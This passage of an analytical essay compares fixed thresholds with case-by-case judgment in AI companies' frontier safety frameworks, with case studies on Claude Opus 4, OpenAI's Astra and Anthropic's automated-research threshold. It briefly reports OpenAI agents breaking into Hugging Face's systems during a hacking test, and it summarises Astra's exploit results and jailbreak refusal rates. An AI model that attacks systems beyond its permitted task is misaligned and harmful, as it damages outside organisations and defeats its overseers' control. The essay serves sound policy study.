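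Version 2, from April 2025, has only two levels, high and critical, and no longer tracks persuasion. A model that reaches the high level needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one that reaches the critical level also needs them during development. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a panel of its own staff, reviews the evidence on a model's abilities and a separate report on whether the safeguards are good enough, then makes recommendations to the company's leaders, who decide. Automated test scores help to show where to look, but they do not settle whether a model has crossed a threshold. The 2023 version also had such a group and gave leaders the final decision, subject to the board. The biggest change is that the framework now requires a finding that safeguards are "sufficient" instead of setting a fixed limit on the remaining risk, which gives the group far more discretion. OpenAI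 has been rewriting the framework again since August 2026.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, first published in May 2024, has followed tests with judgment from the start. It describes "critical capability levels" at which a model could cause severe harm without extra protection. The company runs early-warning tests that should trigger before a model reaches one of these levels. An alert leads to a closer look and a response plan, but it does not establish that the model has reached the level. In September 2025 the company explained more fully how it combines these tests with a wider analysis of a model's abilities and decides whether the risk is acceptable. This resembles the line that starts a review, except that the company reviews itself. It avoids Anthropic's difficulty with the replication trigger, since an early alert has few consequences. But a company can also receive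 an alert, conclude that the model is still short of the level, and carry on.

### What Anthropic had promised

People had good reasons to understand Anthropic's policy as binding. In version 1.0, Anthropic expected the level 3 requirements to be "difficult, binding constraints". Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, its 2023 submission to the British government, called the commitment to pause "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy. Employees repeated the point in conversation, according to Habryka. Anthropic had always said that it would revise the document, and version 1.0 set out how, but the company expected most changes to be incremental, such as adding a level or adjusting the tests. A careful reader in 2023 would have expected the pause to survive those revisions.

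Anthropic's exceptions to its commitment also changed. In 2023 it could imagine loosening its restrictions substantially only in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Even then, it would consult governments before acting and explain its reasons publicly as far as possible. It also wrote that other models posing a catastrophic risk did not make it acceptable for Anthropic's to do so, because that reasoning would encourage a race to the bottom.

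By version 2.2, a footnote had reversed that position. Under it, Anthropic might lower its own requirements if another developer was about to cross a threshold without equivalent protections and this posed a serious risk to the world, because Anthropic would be adding little to the total risk. It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. The published lists of changes do not mention the footnote, so anyone who relied on them would have missed the most important qualification to the pause.

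Anthropic never announced that it was using this clause. When it published version 3.0, it said it had not yet faced the situation it feared, in which it paused while less careful developers continued. The 2023 text allowed an exception for a reckless state, and the 2025 text allowed one for a reckless rival. Since 2026 Anthropic has promised to delay only when it has evidence that its rivals are behind or careful. OpenAI's 2025 framework similarly allows it to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Google DeepMind described its protections as recommendations for the industry that would be effective only if other developers also adopted them.

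The argument for version 3.0 depends on how rivals react. Suppose three careless developers each add 2 percentage points a year to the chance of a catastrophe, and a careful one adds 1, for a total of 7. If the careful developer pauses and the others' risk stays the same, the total falls to 6. The pause raises the total only if it adds more than 1 point to the others' combined risk, perhaps because they lose the benefit of the careful developer's safety research or because careless companies then set the norms. That could be true, but Anthropic asserts it without an estimate. Its rivals could make the same argument, since few companies consider themselves careless, and if they all accepted it, nobody would pause.

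The reaction was less hostile than this history might suggest. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, viewed version 3.0 negatively at first but came to a mixed view. Even Habryka, who felt Anthropic had broken its word, thought the old policy was unworkable. Many critics objected mainly to how firmly the company had once presented the promise and how long people had relied on it.

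### Did fixed triggers fail?

Anthropic's changes in 2024 and 2026 had different causes. In 2024 it gave up fixed tests because it thought they measured danger badly and would soon be out of date. The tests would have had these problems whoever wrote them. If California's legislators had copied the five replication tasks into law in 2023, the law would have tied the tests to an open-source model, MPT-7B-Instruct, and to Anthropic's service, even though the company had warned that one task would need modifying if that service changed dramatically. A regulator could have replaced the tasks every year, but it would have needed to use judgment, as Anthropic did. The 2024 change is therefore evidence against writing particular tests into a policy that is hard to amend.

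Anthropic's experience is weaker evidence against bright lines in general. It loosened the replication trigger because it thought the line was in the wrong place, and nobody has since shown that a better line was impossible. It also never tried a bright line for weapons, since every version of its framework used a standard there.

Anthropic's decision to drop its pause commitment is weak evidence about fixed triggers, because by February 2026 its policy had few left. Two executives decided whether a model had crossed a threshold by judging an argument, and the company complained that its thresholds were too ambiguous. That complaint could equally support writing clearer thresholds. Supporters of judgment will reply that Anthropic failed to find clear lines for biological weapons despite having over two years and a strong interest in doing so. Both sides can therefore cite the episode as evidence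 about tests, but Anthropic attributed dropping the pause to competition. A law binding every American developer would remove most of that reason, although it would not stop a Chinese rival from continuing.

The case against self-imposed commitments is stronger, although such commitments sometimes work. Anthropic says that the prospect of level 3 pushed it to develop better filters against weapons misuse, and that it put the protections in place without being certain that its models needed them. It describes the burden on the company as reasonable. Anthropic kept the commitment while the burden was manageable and withdrew it before the higher levels could make the burden heavy. This fits the earlier payoff example, in which a developer keeps its promise only while breaking it would hurt the developer more than pausing would.

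No government has yet attached a serious consequence to a fixed threshold for what a model can do. The compute thresholds in American and European law are fixed and come from outside the companies, but they lead to paperwork, assessments and risk reduction, and none of them automatically stops a developer from training or releasing a model. So far, there is evidence that companies loosen their own thresholds under pressure, but none on whether a legislature's threshold would withstand it.

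## Three threshold decisions made by judgment in 2025 and 2026

The best evidence on how judgment works comes from companies applying their own thresholds, and three of those decisions have enough public documentation to reconstruct. In May 2025 Anthropic had to decide how to protect Claude Opus 4 from people who might want to make biological weapons. In August and September 2026 OpenAI had to decide how dangerous its Astra model's hacking abilities were. Between August and November 2026 Anthropic had to decide whether AI was speeding up the company's research enough to cross its research threshold. Each company judged its own work under a policy it had written, and no single test score was decisive.

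### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 with a system card, a report on a model's tests and risks. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) quotes the card's finding of "substantially increased risk in certain parts of the bioweapons acquisition pathway". The threshold covered any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use biological weapons. Anthropic concluded that it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed this threshold, though it did not conclude that it had, and activated its level 3 safeguards. These protect against theft of the model's weights and against universal jailbreaks, which work on almost any forbidden question.

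Under the affirmative-case rule Anthropic adopted in 2024, doubt about whether a model had reached a threshold was enough to require more safeguards. If a model's abilities were not "sufficiently far away" from every threshold, Anthropic could release it only after putting the level 3 safeguards in place and confirming through a further assessment that it needed nothing stronger.

An example with invented figures shows how this shifts the burden of proof. Suppose a company considers a model dangerous if it makes novices three times as likely to succeed at planning a weapon. A small trial finds that they are 2.2 times as likely to succeed, but the true figure could plausibly be between 1.4 and 3.5. A company that has to act only when it has shown that the model is above the threshold will do nothing. A company that has to act unless it can rule this out will add safeguards, because 3.5 is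 above 3. A larger trial might narrow the range to between 1.9 and 2.6, and then neither company would have to act. The first company therefore loses nothing by running small, inconclusive trials, while the second has a good reason to pay for better ones.

The phrase "cannot rule out" does not specify how likely danger must be before a company acts. If leaving a dangerous model unprotected does 20 times as much harm as protecting a harmless one, a company should protect the model whenever the chance of danger is above 1 in 21, or about 5%. But a company could say it "cannot rule out" danger when the chance is 1% or 40%, and it could relax its approach over time without changing the wording of its policy.

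Anthropic's later decisions make this a practical worry. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic training make a known weapon, a question that had been in doubt in 2025. It judged that the model fell short of the next threshold, for novel weapons, but admitted "some uncertainty". It released the general version of the model with the same biological safeguards as its predecessor. In 2025 Anthropic had treated uncertainty as a reason to act, but this time it did not. The company may have been much less uncertain in the second case, but it did not publish a probability for either.

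Two months later, expert teams spent up to 16 hours using the next model, Mythos 5.2, on tasks such as designing a bacteriophage, a virus that infects bacteria. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model, Opus 5.5, but gave no report more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with Anthropic that the model had not crossed the second threshold, but wanted to know what higher number would have changed the company's mind.

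A fixed trigger could have led Anthropic to release Opus 4 with or without the new safeguards, depending on what the trigger was. If it had been a trial showing that novices did dangerously well with the model, Anthropic would have released Opus 4 without the safeguards, because it never claimed to have shown that. If it had been a low threshold score, Anthropic would have added the safeguards, possibly to an earlier and weaker model as well. Anthropic took the precaution in May 2025 largely because of a default it had fixed in advance, and a legislature could write the same default into law without knowing which tests the experts would use.

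### OpenAI's Astra

Under OpenAI's framework, a model can reach the Critical level for hacking in two ways. It can find unknown flaws, called zero-days, of every severity level in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and turn them into working attacks without human help. Or it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal.

OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, published on 7 August 2026, that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. It had run the evaluations over the previous few days and reached this conclusion only the night before. Without waiting for a firmer answer, it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, and began monitoring the model's actions and written reasoning wherever the model was acting on its own. It also promised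 to have government agencies and selected safety organisations test the model.

On 1 September, 25 days later, OpenAI designated Astra as Critical, the first model to receive that rating. The company cited several kinds of evidence. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI did not fully trust this result because the model might have seen some of the answers in training. It therefore built a new version from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. On this version, Astra took control of the target far more often than OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two zero-days that nobody had asked it to find. In tests led by experts, it also built an attack on a well-defended browser that let it run commands on the user's computer as soon as the browser opened a web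 page. It also combined several flaws in a well-defended operating system to go from an ordinary user's permissions to complete control.

The published evidence does not quite match the definition. OpenAI described successful attacks on one browser and one operating system, whereas the first route requires "many" systems and flaws of every severity. OpenAI may have had more evidence than it published, or it may have interpreted its own wording in a way that made the threshold easier to reach. It could have argued that, on a literal reading, Astra was still below the threshold, but it did not.

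OpenAI also found on 1 September that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release, and it began a restricted release two days later. A small group of testers got access to the model's advanced hacking abilities first, and others were to follow through a programme for defenders. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of attempts to trick it into helping with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If an attacker made ten such attempts, each with an independent 8.5% chance of success, at least one would succeed about 59% of the time. OpenAI has other defences, including software that checks conversations and closer monitoring of riskier accounts, so the real risk should be lower. The company still had to judge whether these safeguards were "sufficient", and it did not publish a level of risk that would have been too high.

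The threshold may also not explain the whole delay. Earlier in the summer, OpenAI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of the agents' hacking ability. In response, OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks. It held back larger training runs for future versions of Astra until 28 August, four days before it announced that Astra was Critical. Without the break-in, the finding of 7 August might have led to a much shorter delay.

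A fixed trigger based on ExploitBench, say at 90%, would have caught Astra. But it would also have caught a weaker model that had memorised the answers, and it could not have distinguished Astra from a much more dangerous successor, because neither could score above 100%. OpenAI's staff noticed the problem and replaced the test within weeks, the kind of correction that supporters of judgment have in mind. Under the fixed limit in OpenAI's first framework, Astra's safeguards would have had to lower its risk by two levels, to medium, before release. OpenAI would still have had to judge whether they did, but it would have found it harder to argue that a model with Astra's abilities was only a medium risk than that its safeguards were sufficient.

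### Anthropic's research threshold

Anthropic does not think it is close to a model that could replace all its research staff, so the decision depended on the other way of reaching its research threshold, a doubled rate of progress. For the threshold to be reached this way under the July 2026 wording, Anthropic must "observe or expect" the doubling. It must also find it plausible that much of the doubling is due to automation, and likely that the trend will lead to further acceleration.

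The word "expect" allows the company to act on a forecast. Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that this is useful because benchmark scores arrive after the research that produced them, so a company that waits for the scores may discover an acceleration too late to respond.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, described the situation as of 15 July, a week after that wording took effect. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that early indicators pointed to an acceleration of "less than a factor of 2". It was fairly confident that progress had sped up in 2025 for reasons other than AI, though it thought AI had been a key factor in keeping the pace up. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic was less confident than before in its assessment of an unreleased model, because its most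 concrete tests no longer registered improvements.

The private version was less reassuring. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic's central estimate was just under 2, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote there that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

The public learned this because Anthropic had invited METR to examine its data. METR's staff studied internal figures and interviewed employees from mid-August to late October. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold by then. METR calculated that the private report's figures implied an acceleration of 1.97. According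 to Brinsa, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". However, Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the company had not crossed the threshold by 15 July.

The gap was small. In the policy's own example, doubling the rate of progress turns a ninefold yearly gain into an 81-fold one, and a rate 1.97 times as fast would give about a 76-fold gain. Nobody can measure AI progress precisely enough to tell these apart. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's estimate that scores on Anthropic's index of benchmark results had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. In the policy's example, that interval runs from a 27-fold gain to a 470-fold one. Read loosely as odds, it implies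 a roughly 40% chance that the true rate had at least doubled.

METR had less doubt about the other conditions. Its staff attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, and saw no significant bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read her colleagues' report alongside Anthropic's policy and thought the company had already crossed the threshold.

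People who accept the same measurements can still disagree about the baseline. Suppose progress ran at 10 points a year until 2025, rose to 14 for reasons unrelated to AI, and then reached 20 with AI's help. The rate has doubled from 10 but not from 14. Under the July wording, 14 becomes the baseline if that pace lasted long enough, and progress would have to reach 28 points a year to count as doubled.

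Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and American law requires companies that do this to describe their risks to investors. Zinner compared three versions of the relevant paragraph. On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November, it added that this had already occurred in the past, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold but had not designated any current model as exceeding it. On 10 November, it dropped that last statement and disclosed that it had determined it had met the threshold. It based this determination on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

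The day before, the company had released Mythos 5.2. It wrote in the system card that it did not consider this model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other concerns where the company's research is heading. Mowshowitz objected strongly to the card, because METR had estimated days earlier that research at Anthropic was moving about 1.9 times as fast as before, and perhaps three times. The speed of research depends on every model and person in the company, so Anthropic was always unlikely to find one model responsible for doubling it, and assessing models one at a time made the threshold look further away than it was.

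The statement of 2 November is also hard to interpret. Anthropic reaches the threshold as soon as it expects a doubling, so saying that it may soon reach the threshold means that it may soon expect a doubling. A company that thinks it will probably expect a doubling soon more or less expects one already. Anthropic wrote only "may", so it did not contradict itself, but when a threshold depends on a company's expectation, the company has a good deal of freedom over when to announce that expectation.

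Crossing the threshold did not require a pause. Anthropic planned to log all its critical AI development and have AI search the logs for threats, pursue ambitious security research, examine its models' behaviour systematically, and get better at finding jailbreaks than the outsiders it pays to look for them. On 10 November it was still "evaluating the implications", and about three weeks later it announced the 14-day wait before new models help with research. It had also told investors that it was considering changes to the policy to preserve human control over frontier model development, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold*.

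If the policy had required a measured doubling, Anthropic would not have crossed the threshold even in November, because the central estimates were 1.97 for July and 1.9 for October. Judgment therefore led to an earlier decision than that rule would have. But a fixed line with a safety margin, set at 1.5, would have been crossed by late September, when Anthropic published an estimate of at least 1.5 in the system card for Opus 5.5. Anyone drafting a fixed line would also have to specify which models count. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could argue that progress had jumped once and then continued at its old rate. The continuing acceleration shows up once the company's unreleased models are included.

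### Quick to act in two cases, slow in the third

| | Claude Opus 4 | Astra | Automated research |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the company acted | While it was unsure | While it was unsure | After it had decided that it had met the threshold |
| Time from published doubt to a finding | No finding at the time | 25 days | About three months |
| What followed | Safeguards on release | Partial pauses, then a restricted release | Security and monitoring plans, then a short wait |
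| A fixed line requiring proof | Probably no safeguards | Depends on how one reads "many" systems | Not crossed |
| A fixed line with a safety margin | Safeguards, perhaps earlier | Crossed | Crossed by September |

Anthropic treated doubt differently in 2025 and 2026. In August 2026 it privately thought it plausible that progress had more than doubled. That would have been enough to act on if the rule it had applied to Opus 4 had also covered research. But under the current policy, the research threshold is met only if "we determine" that one of the two routes applies. Anyone who thinks it has been crossed therefore has to make the case, and the company can wait for better evidence while there is doubt. Anthropic could change this without better tests by adopting the rule from its earlier policy.

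The companies may also have considered how much acting would hurt their business. Filters against questions about weapons affect few customers, and restricting Astra's hacking abilities still left OpenAI with a product to sell. A finding about automated research could slow down everything an AI company does. Both companies acted on doubt most quickly where it would hurt their business least, as one would expect from people judging their own case. But three decisions are too few to prove that business interests influenced them, and research speed is also much harder to measure than hacking. Anthropic did eventually make a finding that was awkward for a company about to sell shares, when it could have kept citing an estimate below 2.

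None of the three findings kept a model off the market for more than a few weeks. Anthropic released Opus 4 with its new safeguards in place, OpenAI declared Astra Critical and safe to release in the same announcement, and Anthropic's research finding came a day after it released a new model. A company may be more willing to admit it has crossed a threshold once it has decided it can carry on.

### What outsiders could check

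Anyone could read Opus 4's 123-page system card and try to get past the model's filters. But nobody outside Anthropic could tell how close the model was to the threshold, because Anthropic had not set a score to compare it with. Newman and colleagues objected that private companies "must not be the only ones deciding" what is safe enough. They also pointed to Google, which had reported that its Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview model had crossed a fixed early-warning line for hacking. Readers of that report knew the line had been crossed, although Google still decided what to do about it.

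OpenAI published its definition of Critical, the dates of both findings and examples of what Astra could do, so outsiders could compare the evidence with the definition. They could not easily repeat the work, because the newer test was internal and the published results came from a version of Astra with fewer restrictions than ordinary users get. The two zero-days will be easier to confirm once OpenAI has finished disclosing them to the software's maintainers. OpenAI did not say in either announcement who made the decision or whether anyone disagreed.

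The research threshold received by far the closest outside examination, but the public could check very little of it. METR takes no payment from the companies it assesses, though they give it access to their models. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's conclusion that the public August report "overall understates" the acceleration. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but he argued in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help other developers go faster.

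The redactions covered forecasts for future models, according to Zinner, and Anthropic based its 10 November finding on what it expected from such models. It did not tell investors which models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. An outsider would need those forecasts to argue that Anthropic had crossed its threshold too late, or had not crossed it at all.

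## How often the decision recurs and when the evidence arrives

In all three cases, the company was answering a question for the first time. Anthropic had never needed its level 3 safeguards before Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI had never rated a model Critical before Astra. Writing a detailed rule for a decision made only once seems wasteful, which is probably the most practical argument for leaving AI thresholds to judgment. The strength of that argument depends on how many such decisions there are and whether better evidence will arrive in time to help with them.

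### Paying once or paying every time

A legislature that wants to keep factories from poisoning rivers can publish a list of banned chemicals, which means paying for studies of each one. Or it can simply ban the release of "hazardous" chemicals. The second law costs almost nothing to write, but every factory has to find out what is hazardous, and a court has to find out again whenever somebody sues. Kaplow thinks the list is better for chemicals that many small businesses use, such as dry-cleaning fluid, because one study saves all of them from doing their own. For a chemical that hardly anyone uses, the study may never be needed.

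Kaplow set out this reasoning in 1992, and he credits Ehrlich and Posner (1974), in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Rulemaking*, with an earlier analysis of how the two forms affect legal costs. The core of it fits in one inequality. Let P be the cost of writing a norm, c the cost of applying it once, and n the number of times somebody has to apply it, with r for the rule and s for the standard. The rule costs Pᵣ + ncᵣ in total and the standard costs Pₛ + ncₛ, so the rule is cheaper when

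n > (Pᵣ − Pₛ) / (cₛ − cᵣ).

Suppose, using invented figures, that writing a precise test for whether a model can help a novice make a biological weapon takes 300 staff-days, and writing a vague standard takes 50. Applying the test to a model takes 5 staff-days. Applying the standard takes 30, because people have to gather the evidence and argue about it. The test takes 250 more staff-days to write and saves 25 per decision, so the total work is equal at 10 decisions.

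Writing a test is worth the work only if people use it for enough decisions before it goes out of date. The table divides that work by the number of decisions people make before they have to write a new test.

| Decisions before a rewrite | Rule, staff-days per decision | Standard, staff-days per decision |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 80 | 42.5 |
| 10 | 35 | 35 |
| 25 | 17 | 32 |
| 50 | 11 | 31 |

This is harsh on the rule because it assumes that every rewrite takes as much work as the first draft. If updating the test took 60 staff-days, a rule that needed an update every four decisions would take 20 staff-days per decision in the long run, less than the 30 it takes just to apply the standard. Kaplow points out that agencies often revise detailed rules, and that standards also change, but without an announcement. How easily an AI threshold's test can be replaced therefore matters more than how long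 the first version will last. Anthropic's objection that its tests changed too often for its board to approve them beforehand was about the work of revision.

The difference of 250 staff-days is about one person's work for a year, which a company that spends over $100 million on a training run would hardly notice. Saving drafting time alone is therefore a weak reason to prefer case-by-case judgment for AI. How often the decision recurs matters more because it affects how well developers can predict the decision and how good people become at making it.

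### The cost of guessing

The cost of applying a norm includes what developers spend working out what it requires, which a regulator may overlook. Kaplow notes that regulators may care more about their own costs than about everyone else's. Suppose the agency in the example does 10 of the 30 staff-days of work per decision under the standard and 2 of the 5 under the rule, and the developer does the rest. If the agency counted only its own time, it would see a rule as saving 8 staff-days per decision. It would not think one worth writing until it expected more than 31 decisions, and so would keep the standard about three times as long as it should.

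Developers reserve computing power and hire safety staff long before anybody rules on the finished model, so under a standard each of them must forecast how the authority will interpret "significant help". If twelve developers each spent 30 staff-days on that forecast, the total would be 360 staff-days, more than it would have taken to write the rule.

Guesses can also go wrong in ways that affect safety. If a developer is liable for everything on one side of a vague line and for nothing on the other, a little extra care might save it from a huge penalty, so it will tend to take too much care. Kaplow adds that very high uncertainty can have the opposite effect. He also argues that when learning the details of the law costs too much, people with little to gain from an activity may give it up even though it might have been legal, while people with a lot to gain may go ahead. In AI, a vague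 standard might lead a university laboratory to drop a harmless model while a company with billions at stake releases a doubtful one.

Schuett and colleagues, who want regulation to start with principles, assume that frontier developers can handle regulatory uncertainty. They say a more rules-heavy approach might be better if their assumptions are wrong. The assumption about uncertainty is reasonable for companies with revenues above $500 million, which have enough lawyers to deal with it. It becomes less reasonable if lawmakers lower the compute threshold or training becomes cheaper, because smaller developers would then also have to guess what the principles require.

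Predictability matters less when an authority has to approve a model before its release. Kaplow mainly analyses people who act first and face a court later, and he says the analysis changes for licences, where the ruling comes before the conduct. A developer that misjudges what a licensing authority will approve wastes a training run, but the dangerous model stays off the market, whereas a developer that misjudges how a court will rule has already released the model. Licensing authorities can still save work by settling a common question once for a whole class of cases.

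When a company applies its own standard, outsiders do nearly all the guessing. Investors who read Anthropic's warning of 2 November had little to help them predict when the company would meet its research threshold or what it would do then.

### How many decisions there are

Anthropic released seven models in 2025: Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 in May, Opus 4.1 in August, Sonnet 4.5 in September, Haiku 4.5 in October and Opus 4.5 in November. OpenAI released at least eight language models that year, from o3-mini in January to GPT-5.2 in December. Anthropic's pace seems to have risen since. It published system cards for at least three models between the start of September and 9 November 2026, a rate of about 15 a year.

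Some of the twelve companies with safety frameworks release models much less often. If the twelve averaged four releases a year each, they would make 48 release decisions in total. With the invented costs above, a company that wrote its own test and released seven models a year would need about 17 months to reach 10 decisions. A legislature that wrote one test for all twelve would need about 11 weeks. This is a reason for a shared rule even if companies can be trusted to judge themselves. When each company writes its own policy, the drafting cost is repeated twelve times, and no company applies its policy often enough to recover much of that cost.

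However, a large number of decisions favours a rule only if the decisions are alike. Courts hear many negligence cases, but Kaplow observes that some kinds involve facts nobody could have expected, so the number of cases is a poor guide to whether a rule would help. Anthropic's 2025 decisions on biological weapons risk were more alike. After Opus 4 received level 3 safeguards in May, Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 received them too, while the weaker Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5 stayed at level 2. Arguably only Opus 4 raised a new question. A simple rule could have settled most of the other decisions, for example by requiring level 3 safeguards for any model that does at least as well on the same tests as a model that already has them.

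Courts do something similar when they set a precedent, which Kaplow describes as partly converting a standard into a rule. The Opus 4 decision worked like a precedent inside Anthropic, although nothing obliged the company to follow it.

Decisions about research speed are much rarer and less alike. A company may have to decide only once that AI has doubled its rate of progress, and its rivals will have different data and baselines. Anthropic also worded this threshold three ways between February and July 2026. At seven releases a year, it would have released about one model under each wording. Even at 15 a year, it would have released two or three, too few to justify the work of writing a detailed rule unless updating it took very little effort.

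Releases are only part of the count, because companies also test unreleased models. Outsiders don't know how many versions a company trains and uses internally, but the testing schedule in Anthropic's first policy gives some idea of how often the question could come up. If effective compute grows about twelvefold a year, as Anthropic's later estimates imply, the schedule's condition of a fourfold increase in effective compute would be met a little under twice a year, and its three-month condition four times.

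A newer question, whether a project counts as safety work, could arise far more often. During Anthropic's 14-day wait, a company with hundreds of researchers might have to answer it every day. Each answer matters little, and many projects will resemble one another, so a written list of permitted work would probably take less effort and give more consistent answers than asking a manager each time.

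### Few, unlike and high-stakes decisions

Read literally, Kaplow's model favours a standard for the most serious AI decisions, because they are few and varied and a mistake could do enormous harm. If an AI model might help somebody start a pandemic, a company or an agency can afford to have fifty experts spend a month on it, so the high cost of applying a standard is no obstacle. This argument seems right for the research threshold.

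High stakes also make rules more valuable, though. The formula assumes that the rule and the standard lead to equally good decisions and differ only in the staff-days they take. When a single mistake could kill thousands of people, the quality of the decisions matters far more than the staff-days, and the formula doesn't measure which form leads to fewer mistakes. Supporters of case-by-case judgment therefore have to show that people judge well even when they do so rarely.

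Rare decisions give reviewers little practice and make it hard to tell good reviewers from bad ones. Suppose one reviewer would wrongly clear 5% of dangerous models and another would wrongly clear 20%. After ten dangerous models, the better reviewer has a 60% chance of a perfect record (0.95¹⁰) and the worse one has an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰). Even a perfect record would leave some doubt about which reviewer one has, and at the current pace it might take years for ten dangerous models to come up. Judging the reviewer would take even longer in practice, because a wrongly cleared model may never cause visible harm, in which case nobody would learn of the mistake.

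People who write rules have as few cases to learn from as people who decide case by case. If nobody knows how test scores relate to danger, a fixed score will reflect that ignorance until someone revises it. Lack of practice is a better reason to get practice by other means than to fix a rule. An agency could remove the names from the evidence on older models, give it to several panels and see how often they agreed. It could also pay for a controlled trial with novices. Courts learn from one case at a time, and Kaplow thinks it may be more efficient to commission a study at the start than to wait for the right case to appear.

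The other reply is that the decisions are no longer few. This is true of releases, and even more so of internal use, but most of the growth is in updates to existing models. It is still rare for a model to be the first with a new dangerous ability. It would be sensible to use a fixed rule for updates and case-by-case judgment for new dangerous abilities.

The rule would have to compare each update with the right model. If every update were 5% more capable than the last and the rule compared it only with its predecessor, no single change would look large, yet ten of them would compound to a 63% improvement (1.05¹⁰). Anthropic's 2024 policy avoided this by comparing each model with the last one the company had assessed in full. Even with the right comparison, a faster route for updates would make people less likely to notice a dangerous ability that nobody had thought to test for.

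### When the evidence arrives

Drafters also have to choose when to write a rule. Parisi, Fon and Ghei (2001), in *The Value of Waiting in Lawmaking*, compare passing a law to investing in a productive asset. Lawmakers commit resources before the benefits arrive, cannot recover those resources if the law fails, and can often postpone the decision. Waiting is valuable if they will learn something in the meantime, but they lose the law's benefits while they wait.

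The invented figures from earlier can illustrate how the two effects trade off. Suppose a trial will finish in a year and has a 50% chance of showing that the planned test is useless. Drafters who write the rule today use 300 staff-days and have a 50% chance of needing another 300 next year, for an average of 450. Drafters who wait use 50 staff-days to write a standard for the year and 300 to write the rule afterwards, for a total of 350. But each decision during the year takes them 25 staff-days longer, so waiting saves time only if fewer than four decisions come up. A company that releases two models a year might wait, while a legislature that oversees 48 releases a year would do better to write the rule now and expect to revise it.

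In the model Fagan and Khan summarise, lawmakers delay to the extent that four conditions hold: they cannot recover the cost of making the law, the legal environment is becoming more certain, the value of having the rule is growing, and its immediate benefits are small. AI meets these conditions only partly. Drafting costs are hard to recover, and a rule probably does become more valuable as models improve. But the legal environment is probably not becoming more certain, since Anthropic's reasons for not fixing its tests barely changed between 2024 and 2026. The immediate benefits could also be large, now that OpenAI has released a model with Critical hacking abilities, even if only to some users at first.

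How long a legislature should wait before passing a law depends on how precise the law will be. Obidzinski and Deffains (2006) find in *Real Options Theory for Law Makers* that waiting is more valuable when rules are more precise, because precise rules are less flexible in fast-changing fields. A legislature that does not want to wait can therefore pass a vaguer law now. This supports starting with principles, as Schuett and colleagues recommend. The finding is a weaker objection to Westover's crude limits, such as a six-month wait before using a new model in research, because that wait does not depend on any test that a trial might discredit.

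When lawmakers move a line, developers who have already trained a model under the old one will object and may ask for an exemption. Exempting every model trained before the change would reward developers for rushing to finish, even though an exemption seems fair. Kaplow argues that people who expect exemptions or compensation invest too much because they do not bear the risk that the law will change. He also distinguishes between two reasons for changing a rule. If researchers discover that a type of model was dangerous all along, it makes sense to apply the new line to models already in use, and sometimes even to make their developers pay for past harm. If the models became dangerous only because cheap laboratory equipment recently went on sale, there is no reason to penalise developers for what they did before then.

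Delaying a model's release, like delaying a law, allows time to gather evidence. A developer can never recall published weights, so releasing them is at least as irreversible as passing a law. OpenAI kept Astra from the public while doubts about it remained. A rule requiring developers to do this with any model in doubt would be most useful against harms that could happen before anyone had gathered the evidence, since in the worst case a pandemic would itself be the first convincing proof that a model can help cause one.

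Sometimes there is no time for case-by-case judgment. If a company's monitoring software finds at three in the morning that an AI agent is attacking another firm's servers, the people who could weigh the evidence are asleep, and the attack may be over before they have read the first log. Someone has to decide in advance that the software will stop the agent. A large number of alerts is another reason to decide in advance. If the software raised 1,000 alerts a day and a person needed half an hour to judge each one, the company would need more than 60 people working full shifts.

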